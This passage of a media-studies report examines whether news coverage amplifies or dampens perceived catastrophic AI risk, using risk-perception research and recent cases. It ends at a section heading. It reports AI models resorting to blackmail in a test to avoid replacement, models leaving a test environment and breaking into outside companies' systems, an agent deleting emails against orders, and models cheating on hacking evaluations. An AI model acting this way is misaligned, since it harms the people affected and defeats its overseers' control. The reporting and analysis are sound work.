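# How news coverage raises or lowers the perceived risk of advanced AI

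## How news turns a hazard into a public concern

Most people learn about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from the news. They cannot inspect the systems, and the worst outcomes that researchers warn of have never happened, so they have little experience to judge by. News reports can therefore easily make the danger look larger or smaller than it is.

Two hazards can be about equally dangerous and cause very different levels of alarm. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) listed smoking, driving without a seat belt and indoor radon (a radioactive gas that seeps into houses) as serious dangers that had drawn little public interest, and noted that some minor accidents had severely disrupted whole industries. This section examines what news contributes to the difference.

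*Hazard* is the actual potential for harm, meaning how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, while *perceived risk* is how dangerous people believe something to be. Risk analysts usually measure hazard by multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. By that measure, a society should be indifferent between one certain death and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths, but hardly anyone is. People also care whether they chose the risk, whether they can control it, and whether it could kill a great many at once.

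*Catastrophic AI risk* is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or human extinction. It is the extreme case among many AI risks. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, covers risks ranging from discrimination and fraud to cyberattacks and systems that pursue goals nobody intended.

### The social amplification framework

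Kasperson's group took the central image of its *social amplification of risk* framework from communications theory, where a transmitter strengthens or weakens a signal on its way from source to receiver. In the framework, media, institutions and social groups do the same to information about a hazard. As they pass it along, they can *amplify* perceived risk, which means raising it, or *dampen* it, which means lowering it. Kasperson's group calls dampening "attenuation".

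The process starts with a risk event, which can be an accident, a report or a discovery, such as the finding that industrial gases were depleting the ozone layer. This broad definition matters for AI because no AI catastrophe has occurred, and the available events are warnings, test results and smaller failures.

People draw risk signals from the event. *The social amplification and attenuation of COVID-19 risk perception* defines a risk signal as a message about a hazard that affects how serious or manageable people think it is. One message can carry several layers of meaning. A report on a factory might include a measurement (so many milligrams a day), an inference (this threatens health), a judgement (this exceeds the legal limit) and a symbol ("big business"). Kasperson and colleagues suspected that adding or removing symbols changes a message more than anything else.

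The signals then pass through what they called stations: the scientists who assess a risk, the institutions that manage it, public agencies, campaign groups, opinion leaders, friends and colleagues, and the news media. Each station interprets the message and then composes a new one, and the meaning can change at both steps.

The account of a hazard can change before it reaches journalists. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing a fumigant, ethylene dibromide, while the public was very worried about food and groundwater. The agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that leaded gasoline was also a significant source. Reporters and politicians therefore heard about contaminated food and water but not about exposure through the air. Experts may have a similar influence over AI news; *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts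 and Public* (2024) cites an argument by Neri and Cozman that experts do much to shape what the public thinks of AI risks.

A message keeps changing after publication. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed a message on a controversial topic down a chain, and perceived risk grew along the way. *The social amplification of risk framework*, Kasperson, Webler and colleagues' (2022) review of three decades of work, adds that the messages became shorter and less accurate over a chain of ten people. The review also counts social media among the "stations" that relay risk messages. However, *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* cites Wardman and Löfstedt's argument that a message can spread further without a matching rise in perceived risk.

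People then take in a fraction of the information that reaches them, apply rules of thumb, weigh it against their values, discuss it with people they trust, and either tolerate the risk or act against it. Their actions produce *ripple effects*, which can include new regulation, higher insurance costs and lost trust in institutions. For example, Switzerland once recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. Rival French cheesemakers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers then fell by more than 25%.

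Public reactions to one technology can affect how people see another. In British workshops on removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, participants distrusted assurances of safety because they remembered similar assurances about fracking. Public reactions can also change the hazard itself. False stories about a vaccine lead some parents to refuse it, which makes the disease more likely. Reducing concern about a danger also does harm, because people take few precautions against dangers they don't worry about.

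The 2022 review by Kasperson and colleagues acknowledges that the social amplification of risk is a conceptual framework, not a theory. It sorts events well in hindsight but does not predict which hazard will cause an outcry. Researchers using it have also put more effort into measuring coverage than into finding out how coverage changes people's minds. An early test, *Social amplification of risk*, compared physical consequences, media coverage and public perceptions across 128 hazard events and concluded that amplification substantially shaped the social and economic impacts. It also found that amplification varied systematically with the kind of risk, so public alarm was not random. The James Hutton Institute notes a more fundamental objection, present from the outset, that one cannot speak of amplifying a risk without knowing its true level.

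### Which properties of information amplify

When people lack direct experience, Kasperson and colleagues argued, four properties of the information they receive do most of the work.

Heavy news coverage of a hazard can raise its perceived risk whether or not the coverage is accurate, because repetition keeps people thinking about that danger instead of others and reminds them of past failures. Including reassuring views for balance may not cancel this effect, since, as the physicist Alvin Weinberg observed, it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them.

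Dispute is a second feature of news coverage that can raise perceived risk. When experts argue in public, onlookers may conclude that nobody understands the danger. Sandman, Miller and colleagues (1993) tested something close to this in *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*, using invented news stories about public meetings. Readers of stories full of distrust and controversy rated the risk higher than readers of calm ones, although both received the same information about the risk. This is good evidence that conflict alone can raise perceived risk, at least in the minutes after reading.

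Dramatization, the third, makes a danger easier to picture and remember, as headlines of "Thousands Dead!" did after the Chernobyl reactor disaster. The last is symbolic connotation, meaning a word's associations. People associate nuclear energy with mushroom clouds and solar power with warmth. Illustrating a story about AI with a film robot likewise reminds readers of the film's plot.

Writers on risk repeated this list of four mechanisms for decades, but according to the 2022 review, nobody examined them closely until Ram and Webler applied them to disputes over offshore wind farms. The mechanisms are plausible hypotheses, and some have experimental support, but the size of their effects is unknown.

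### Dread, the unknown and signal value

Public concern also depends on the properties of the hazard. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his collaborators asked people to rate dozens of activities and technologies on many characteristics. Slovic (1987), in *Perception of risk*, reported two main dimensions underlying the ratings. *Dread* combines a feeling of lost control with catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair division of risks and benefits. *Unknown risk* covers dangers that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science or slow to show their harm. Laypeople saw hazards that scored higher on dread as more dangerous and wanted more regulation of them. Experts' ratings tracked expected yearly deaths much more closely.

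Catastrophic AI risk seems likely to rank at the top of both scales. But direct experience can reassure people, as it does with driving, and someone who uses a chatbot every day to write emails may feel little dread of the technology.

The two dimensions help explain an event's *signal value*, the extent to which people take it as a sign of worse to come, apart from the harm it did. A train crash that kills many may cause little wider disturbance, because people think they understand trains. A small mishap in an unfamiliar system may suggest that its managers have lost control of it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports that the partial meltdown of a Pennsylvania reactor in 1979 had no detectable health effects on workers or the public. The accident nevertheless devastated the plant's owner and led to stricter regulation, reduced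 operation of reactors worldwide and greater opposition to nuclear power.

An event can have high signal value without causing physical harm. Kasperson and colleagues give the example of an official who resigns on grounds of conscience, which may lead the public to infer that managers are hiding something. Another example is a regulator's statement that a contaminant poses only a very low risk compared with others. People may take this to mean that the managers do not care about those who will be harmed, so an attempt to reassure the public can increase its concern.

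### What to think about, and how

Dread and signal value concern how people react to a particular danger. *Agenda setting* is the effect of the amount of news coverage on which issues people consider most important. McCombs and Shaw (1972) proposed it after finding a close match between the issues that voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, named as the main ones in the 1968 presidential campaign and the issues emphasized in the news available to them.

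McCombs, in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, counts more than 300 later studies. Most compare the order of issues in the news with their order in polls, often using the question "What is the most important problem facing this country today?" On a scale where +1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the great majority of comparisons give +.50 or higher. A correlation doesn't show whether news coverage influences public concern or the reverse, and *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News*, published a decade after the Chapel Hill study, still called the evidence mixed. Later work added laboratory experiments and surveys that followed the same people over time.

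Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) recount in *Agenda-Setting Research* that between 1992 and 1994 the share of Texans who named crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2% to more than a third, while the crime rate fell. Public concern tracked newspaper coverage (a correlation of +.70) and tracked even more closely the number of stories that presented crime as a threat to the average person (+.78). The crime rate plainly did not drive the coverage or the concern, but politicians talking about crime could have driven both.

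More coverage can fail to raise concern, and can even lower it. During the 1990 German election campaign, the tabloid *Bild* increased its reporting on the troubles of former East Germany, but exposure to the paper was associated with less concern about them, apparently because its stories were so optimistic. The effect of coverage also depends on whether people find the subject relevant. McCombs found that the correlation between newspapers' priorities and their readers' was +.68 among people who felt that politics concerned them and were unsure what to think, and +.29 among those with little such need for guidance. Despite saturation coverage of President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky, most Americans were not persuaded that it mattered to how he governed.

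The tone of *Bild* and the threatened Texan are both examples of *framing*, the choice of which aspects of an issue to stress. In the standard account, Entman's *Framing* (1993), a frame can include a definition of a problem, its cause, a moral judgement and a recommended remedy, and what it leaves out may matter as much as what it contains.

Entman's example is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They told people that a disease would kill 600 and offered two programmes. One would save 200 for certain; the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both would save 200 people on average, and 72% chose the certain option. When other participants read that 400 people would die under that same option, only 22% chose it. Entman also cautions that readers bring their own ideas to a text and may not adopt its frame.

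The invented headline "AI model disabled its own monitor in safety test" shows how these concepts differ. Suppose the test took place in a laboratory and nobody was hurt.

- **Volume** is how much of this there is. The story may run once on an inside page or lead every bulletin for ten days, without a word of the headline changing.
- **The frame** is in what surrounds the headline. One reporter describes a programming fault for engineers to repair. Another describes a company that rushed its product, and quotes a senator who wants a law.
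- **Signal value** depends on what the audience thinks the event portends. A reader who believes that engineers understand these systems may be glad the test caught a bug. A reader who believes that nobody understands them may see the first sign of machines slipping out of human control.

Coverage in the first frame could leave signal value low even after ten days, while a single paragraph mentioning that the head of testing had resigned in protest could raise it sharply.

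### Belief, worry and rank

If the headline does have an effect, it might change any of three things, which arguments about AI news often confuse. A person may come to *believe* that AI could cause a catastrophe. They may *worry* about it, which concerns what they feel and how often. Or they may *rank* it above other problems; how high an issue ranks among a person's concerns is its *salience*.

People's belief that AI is dangerous, their worry about it, and the priority they give it can change separately. Someone can accept that AI might end humanity, much as they accept that an asteroid might, without worrying about it. Someone who does worry can still tell a pollster that the most important problem is the price of food. Because respondents are choosing among problems, a jump in inflation can push AI down the list while belief and worry stay the same.

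Agenda-setting studies mostly measure how highly people rank an issue. The experiment by Sandman and colleagues measured perceived risk, which is closer to belief and worry, and its results give no reason to expect that participants would have ranked the issue above crime or taxes.

A newspaper could persuade most of its readers that catastrophic AI risk is real, and they might still rank AI near the bottom of their list of problems. A University of Zurich study found that people distinguish clearly between abstract scenarios of human extinction and tangible problems such as lost jobs, and take the tangible ones particularly seriously. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilization, partly because people avoid thinking about death and see no connection to their own lives.

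## The case that news coverage exaggerates catastrophic AI risk

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has followed technology news for two decades, believes the press has helped spread panic about AI. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, she wrote, "Instead of out-of-control AI, we have out-of-control panic," and complained that prestigious newspapers had taken up the scaremongering of British tabloids.

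Other critics of AI news object more to hype than to predictions of doom. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that reporters exaggerate what AI can do in both optimistic and pessimistic stories. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, makes a similar complaint about technology's critics, who in his view often repeat the industry's boasts as warnings.

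Together, these writers' claims form an argument with four premises: threatening stories attract audiences; journalists borrow from science fiction and ascribe intentions to software; companies gain when their products sound powerful, even dangerously so; and a small network of advocates with rich backers provides many of the warnings that reporters quote. If all four are true, coverage would make catastrophic AI risk look large whatever its actual size, and a sensible reader would discount the coverage. That would leave the reader with one less source of evidence about the risk, but it would not show that the risk is small.

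The argument is also mainly about what the news contains, and exaggerated news doesn't necessarily raise perceived risk. Weiss-Blatt's own newsletter, as quoted on Reletter's *AI Panic* page, describes years of extinction narratives that "failed to resonate" with the public.

### Threat and audiences

The evidence that alarming stories about AI attract more readers comes mostly from individual articles. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, which presents Weiss-Blatt's case, collects several examples from 2023. The *New York Times* published a reporter's unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which Microsoft's chief technology officer called one of the most-read stories in the paper's history. A *Financial Times* essay warning of "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the paper's website that day. A *Guardian* writer said the paper's article on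 worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as its companion on best-case scenarios.

The journalists she interviewed found this unsurprising. Matthew Hutson of the *New Yorker* said that people naturally pay more attention to threats. Ryan Heath, then at *Axios*, defended negative stories by saying that congratulating a company holds nobody to account. A Fox News media column described an article that quoted both an optimist at Meta and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who was losing sleep over the thought of an engineered pathogen. The columnist bet that readers would remember "the guy who can't sleep" rather than the optimist.

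These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because nobody kept a list of the alarming articles that got little attention. The *Guardian* pair is the best of them because it compares two articles on the same theme, but it is only one pair. The Bing story was about a chatbot that tried to break up the reporter's marriage, which is strange enough to attract readers without any threat to humanity.

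Schwarz and Unselt's *Rage against the machine?* (2024) analysed easily accessible YouTube videos about AI from 2018, a year when public attention to the subject briefly peaked. It identified four main ways of presenting AI's effect on society. One stressed high threat, but the most common were the balanced presentation and the one with no threat at all. This suggests that threat doesn't reliably win the largest audiences, since people who make videos for a living should have noticed if it did. Schwarz and Unselt complained that most of the videos told positive or neutral stories that addressed neither the risks nor what society should do about them, which is nearly the opposite of Weiss-Blatt's complaint.

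That was four years before ChatGPT, and YouTube videos are not newspaper coverage, but a more recent collection shows a similar pattern. Free Systems' *Memes > Doom* gathered roughly 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos from 2026, with more than two billion total views. The most common complaint in the hostile videos was that AI is ruining art, and existential risk was less prominent.

The dangers of advanced AI can attract little attention by themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that all the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a group that campaigns on these dangers, together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million. The creator's existing audience seems to have mattered far more than the subject.

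A constant appetite for bad news also cannot explain why coverage changes. Weiss-Blatt herself reports that the mood around AI later shifted from threat towards opportunity. Threat probably does help some stories attract readers, and editors know it. That doesn't make the stories false, just as drawing more readers than a forecast of drizzle doesn't make a hurricane warning false.

### Science fiction and scheming software

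Benj Edwards, who covers AI for *Ars Technica*, told Weiss-Blatt, "We have all been primed and conditioned to expect this to happen." He meant that audiences have watched machines take over the world in films since childhood. A reporter who needs to explain an unfamiliar system in two sentences can fall back on that plot, which casts the machine as a villain with its own goals.

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London that an AI-controlled drone had killed its human operator in a simulation. He said the drone earned points for destroying missile sites and killed the operator because the operator sometimes refused it permission to fire. When its trainers penalized it for that, he said, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to reach it. News organizations around the world ran the story. The Air Force then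 denied that any such simulation had taken place, and Hamilton said that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment.

The strongest example for critics of the coverage may be a story about a killer robot from a military source, which many outlets published before establishing whether the event had happened. The story provided no evidence of how AI systems behave.

Hamilton maintained that the outcome was plausible and that nobody needed to run the experiment to see why. The reasoning is that a system rewarded only for destroying targets gains no reward by sparing whatever stands in the way. This argument is respectable but debatable, and the headlines presented it as an observed result.

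Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that journalists watch the verbs they use to describe AI. They analysed more than 50 stories from the *New York Times*, CNN, the *Financial Times*, TechCrunch and VentureBeat to produce *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (2022). They first presented this work in the newsletter AI Snake Oil. The first pitfall is attributing agency to AI, which they define as describing systems as acting without human supervision, or implying that they soon may. Their example is a sentence about AI "starting to take over" repetitive classroom tasks such as grading.

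Kapoor and Narayanan found the same loose language in dull stories, such as those about automated grading, as in frightening ones, so panic can't be its only cause. However, part of their advice is out of date. In 2022 it was usually wrong to write that an AI system had acted without supervision. When OpenAI models broke into another company's computers in July 2026, reporters who called them "rogue" may have chosen a loaded word, but the models had left their developers' test environment.

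The May 2025 headlines about Claude Opus 4 are harder to call exaggerated, because the reported behaviour did occur. The model's maker, Anthropic, had released it with a long safety report. News outlets focused on one passage and reported in their headlines that the model resorted to blackmail when engineers tried to remove it.

The engineers the model threatened did not exist. Anthropic's testers told the model that it was an assistant at an invented company and gave it emails to read. Some of the emails revealed that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and others revealed that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. They designed the scenario so that the model could only threaten the engineer or accept replacement. Even when the emails indicated that the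 new system shared its values, the model threatened blackmail in 84% of runs. When it had more options, it tended to send pleas to the people in charge.

Readers who saw only the headline might have been misled into picturing an AI system threatening its own developers in an ordinary office. The test was contrived, but it was still informative. It showed that a widely sold model, without being told to blackmail anyone, would produce a threat when it had a motive and the means. Anthropic soon ran similar scenarios on 16 models from several companies, and most of them resorted to blackmail, so the result was not unique to Claude. The tests couldn't establish how often such a situation would arise in normal use, which is what a worried reader most needs to know.

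### What companies gain from sounding dangerous

Vinsel uses the word *criti-hype* for criticism that relies on the industry's own boasts. The critic accepts a company's claim that its product will transform the world but predicts harms instead of the promised benefits. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw connects the idea to the writer Cory Doctorow's example of Meta. Investors put large sums into the company because they believe its technology is extraordinarily good at making people buy things. A critic who accuses Meta of mind control therefore reinforces the belief that attracts those investors.

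The same reasoning applies to extinction, since a product powerful enough to end the world would presumably also be useful to customers. When Vice introduced Vinsel's idea to podcast listeners, it said that talk of technologies ruining us all is "what people tell you when they're selling something". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic gave this suspicion some support in 2023, when they signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

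Companies strongly influence AI news. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, reviewed research on the subject in Nieman Lab's *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* (2024). He granted that Weiss-Blatt had documented a real tendency in some outlets, but concluded that coverage overall was led by industry sources and was generally positive. This supports the premise that reporters repeat company claims but undermines the conclusion that the result is fear, because most of what companies want repeated is good news.

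AI companies' dealings with the press also fit poorly with the theory that they use fear as marketing. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, describes OpenAI and its allies as seeking more positive coverage of their industry, and investors on their side as dismissing some of the worries as science fiction. A defender of the theory can reply that warnings also help a company by encouraging regulation that smaller rivals can't afford. That is possible, but if alarm, reassurance and regulation all count as serving the company, its interests don't help anyone tell which of its statements are exaggerated.

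Even a clear commercial motive would do little to settle whether a company's warning is true. A drug company that says its painkiller is strong enough to kill in overdose may be boasting, but it may also be right. It makes sense to look for evidence that the company doesn't control.

### The network behind the warnings

Weiss-Blatt's most distinctive claim is that the alarm comes from two overlapping movements. One is *rationality*, which formed around the online forum LessWrong and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and tries to improve human reasoning. The other is *effective altruism*, whose followers try to direct money where it will do the most good. Many people in both came to regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival. She says that three rich donors (the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the investor Jaan Tallinn and the now-convicted Sam Bankman-Fried) are responsible for the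 spread of hundreds of organizations concerned with that threat, and that news stories quoting those organizations rarely mention the donors' role.

She gives the example of the Future of Life Institute, which lobbies for strict regulation of AI. She writes that reporters could mention that it is no longer a small charity, since it received more than half a billion dollars from a cryptocurrency donation in 2021. She wants journalists to tell readers who is issuing the warnings, which ideas shaped them and who paid, but she doesn't ask them to denounce the warnings.

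This is good advice, but Weiss-Blatt applies it unevenly. She distinguishes optimists, who "build", from doomsayers, who try to stop them. People who build AI also have money at stake, usually much more of it, and readers need to know that.

The existence of a network is also weak evidence of how its members came to their views, since some donors gave money because they were already worried. The worry also extends beyond the network's amateurs. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) accuses a documentary of treating unequal authorities as equals by placing Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, next to Yudkowsky, whom Weiss-Blatt introduces as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction. Her objection would be stronger if everyone frightened of AI had only the credentials she gives Yudkowsky. But Bengio, who is frightened enough to lose sleep, is the most-cited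 living researcher in any discipline, according to the account that Fox quoted.

### Who pays for AI journalism

Since 2025, the argument about networks has become a dispute over who pays reporters' salaries. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit founded in 2022, trains early-career journalists and pays them to work at outlets such as Bloomberg, *Time* and the *Guardian*. The *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* page in Manifund's database of AI safety grants lists about $26 million in donations to the center. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the foundation that manages Moskovitz's fortune, gave 89% of it.

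The dispute became public after NBC News reported in 2025 that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticized it. Tani reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC that Tarbell had paid the story's author and that the Future of Life Institute, which appears in the story, helps fund Tarbell. NBC quietly added a disclosure. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, said OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. Tarbell and Coefficient Giving both say that donors have no part in coverage decisions, and people at several host newsrooms told Tani that their own editors direct the fellows.

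The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* is a fiercely partisan attack, but it makes a point that these assurances do not address. An organization that chooses which reporters and proposals to fund exercises editorial power without having to touch their copy. In its own appeal to donors, the Tarbell Center says that newsrooms fail to cover AI urgently enough, partly because journalists doubt that AI could transform society within 20 years or pose society-wide risks. It also wants reporters who can recognize "warning shots", meaning early incidents that point to worse ones, and convey them with suitable urgency. In the terms of risk research, Tarbell hopes that reporters will give certain events more signal value. This aim is not neutral, though it may serve the public if the hazard is large.

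The fellows' work offers the critics less support. Tani found that they had produced scoops and that some of their stories were favourable to AI or critical of Anthropic, the company that effective altruists are said to prefer. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whom several of them had interviewed, wrote that their articles were typically more accurate than those of senior colleagues. He was recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell at the time, so his praise carries somewhat less weight.

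The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. But most of its examples are about topics other than human extinction, including chatbots and eating disorders, deepfakes, cheating, and the energy use of data centres.

Tani still advised editors to think twice before accepting reporters paid by an organization with a point of view, and his own outlet, Semafor, had ended its arrangement with a Tarbell fellow after several weeks. The sums have since grown. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) first reported that Tarbell would give $10 million to newsrooms and other reporting projects by the end of 2027. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports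 that the first grants were $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast from the US broadcaster NPR, and $250,000 for an NPR desk covering power and influence.

AI companies also fund journalism. Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised another $10 million, half of it in credits for its own products, to a fellowship programme at the Lenfest Institute. OpenAI also committed $5 million and further credits to local news, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). The Pulitzer Center, which itself funds reporting on AI, accuses the large technology companies of capturing the media through grants while promoting "inevitability and extinction narratives" in *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*. Critics therefore disagree about whether to blame extinction stories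 on the industry or on its opponents.

The Examiner looked only at Tarbell's fellows, so its review can't separate what the donors' money changed from what any reporter assigned to AI in 2025 would have written. A fair test of Tarbell's influence would compare the fellows' stories with those of unfunded colleagues on the same desks, covering the same companies in the same months.

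## The case that news coverage plays down catastrophic AI risk

In December 2024 Shakeel Hashim, the Tarbell Center's grants director, accused journalists of neglecting *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at a wide range of mental tasks. He wrote in *The media reckons with AGI* that most journalists greeted the idea with "an eyeroll and a scoff" and dismissed it as marketing, while many of the people building the systems sincerely expected to succeed within two years. He feared a repeat of how the media covered climate change. The NASA scientist James Hansen warned the US Senate about climate change in 1988, but by Hashim's account reporters then spent decades treating settled science as a dispute between two sides.

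Nobody has to suppress a story for the news to make a large danger look small or remote. Ordinary newsroom habits could be enough.

### Waiting for something to happen

News reports events, and a hypothetical or slowly growing danger may not produce any. In *When AI goes rogue* (2026), which the Star reprinted from the *New York Times*, the writer describes meeting Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in May 2026. Soares was baffled that more journalists weren't covering the threat. The writer admits to not covering it either, because unemployment and data centres seemed more pressing and an article about extinction seemed premature at best and at worst "like scaremongering".

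Two months later, OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then admitted that its own models had broken into three outside organizations. The article appeared in August. Soares's argument had not changed since May, but the writer now had an event to report. This is one journalist's testimony, but it concerns a decision not to write, which no study of published articles can detect.

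Some feared developments may never produce a clear event. A researcher interviewed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes loss of control as a gradual erosion of human oversight. A model might first withhold information and later mislead people, while behaving normally most of the time. People often dismiss the early signs as "glitches". *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) lists several such signs from a few weeks in March, each of which could pass for an isolated oddity. One AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) published an attack on an engineer who had rejected its code. Another kept deleting a Meta safety director's emails while she told it to stop.

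Companies also control when many of these events become public. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, writes in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that the public learned of the break-in only because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. Toner adds that OpenAI gave its announcement an "innocuous title". Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, date the first warning signs inside OpenAI to May 26, eight weeks before that announcement.

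Journalists' need for an event to report on delays coverage but doesn't necessarily reduce it overall. Safety researchers told The Verge that they felt some vindication at finally having something visceral to point to. Waiting for events should therefore produce long gaps in coverage, broken by bursts of alarm.

### The business desk and the security desk

Newsday ran the Associated Press' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) in its business section. The Altoona Mirror, a Pennsylvania newspaper, went further and put *OpenAI blames hacks on AI model going rogue* (2026) under local business, although neither company involved is local.

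Business reporters ask who is winning, which can keep them from asking whether a warning is true. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on keeping AI under human control, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." He put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people widely took this as either a public relations blunder or calculated fear marketing, weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Both interpretations concern the company's fortunes rather than whether Hubinger has good grounds for his estimate.

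Covering the break-in as a security failure also narrows the subject. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", and the Associated Press repeated the phrase. Cyberattacks have a familiar cause, a security flaw, and a familiar remedy, fixing it. One expert told Scientific American that OpenAI should probably have cut its test environment off from the outside world, and another said the company appeared to have monitored it poorly. This is sensible advice, but a reader could conclude that better security would solve the whole problem. Toner's statement that AI developers had long expected such an incident, and still don't know how to prevent one, gives the same break-in much higher signal value.

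Still, the choice of section is weak evidence that coverage reassured anyone. The business-page headlines contained the word "rogue", and security language can be frightening. In an early reaction that Newport collected, the *Wall Street Journal* called the break-in "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares."

### Warnings that stop being news

Warnings of extinction become less newsworthy with repetition. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, describes the years when more than 30,000 people signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development and famous scientists travelled the world warning of disaster. It says people then "moved on" to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties.

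In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives", which drew more than 110 million views. Axios reported that millions of people had "discovered" that leading researchers discuss the odds of human extinction. Yet the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had already put those odds at 10% to 20%, Elon Musk had put them as high as 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly."

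If these well-publicized estimates surprised millions of people, either earlier coverage hadn't reached them or they had forgotten it. This is some of the best evidence that coverage had left people less aware of expert concern than they might have been. But it also shows that an old warning can become news again when someone quits a job over it, as in Kasperson and colleagues' example of the resigning official.

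### False balance

A reporter who gives two sides equal space can make a lopsided dispute look even. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) measured this in American coverage of global warming. They coded a sample of 636 from the 3,543 news articles they found in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal* from 1988 to 2002.

Boykoff and Boykoff's first measure covered 340 articles about whether humans were contributing to warming. Of these, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural fluctuations explained all of it. Another 35% mentioned both views but stressed the human contribution, which they considered closest to the science. Of the rest, 6% stressed doubts about the human contribution and 6% presented it without any opposing view. The second measure covered 367 articles about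 what to do about warming, and 78% of them balanced cautious or voluntary steps against urgent or mandatory ones.

In 1988 and 1989, most of the newspapers' coverage emphasized the human causes of global warming. Balance became common from 1990, as the issue grew more political and a small group of sceptics became prominent in the news. Boykoff and Boykoff cite earlier researchers who explained that a typical journalist has neither the time nor the expertise to check which scientist is right, and so quotes both instead.

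The study measured newspaper content and did not measure readers' beliefs. A post on the science blog Inkstain objected that, according to repeated surveys, the American public strongly accepted the scientific consensus anyway. Another, Inkstain (2008), complained that the study confused what the science says with what ought to be done. That objection weakens the 78% figure, because the choice of policy is partly political and reporters have good reason to present several views, but it does not affect the 53% figure. The habit can also be corrected. Discover's *Why Was U.S. Science Scared to Challenge ExxonMobil?* describes a later study by Maxwell Boykoff, which found that by 2005 and 2006 the same papers no longer differed significantly from the scientific consensus.

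Hashim's comparison fails at the most important point. Boykoff and Boykoff could compare newspaper coverage with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarized extensive measurements and broad scientific agreement. Experts disagree far more about AI catastrophe than climate scientists did about the causes of warming, and there is "no scientific way to determine the odds", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The published figures are personal guesses about different things. Hubinger's is for extinction within ten years, while Amodei's has no stated deadline and could include outcomes short of extinction.

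An article that gives equal space to Hinton and to an unworried researcher may therefore describe the field fairly. Weiss-Blatt made the opposite complaint about a documentary, accusing it of false balance for giving the worried side too much standing. Settling such a dispute requires knowing how expert opinion divides. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complains that coverage leaves readers "uncomfortably short on answers", but experts lack answers too.

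The climate lesson does apply to narrower questions that researchers can test. The UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it examined in a recent study of hacking ability tried to cheat at least some of the time, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. A reporter who set that result against the opinion of someone who had run no tests would repeat the mistake made in climate coverage.

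### Newton on "AI denialism"

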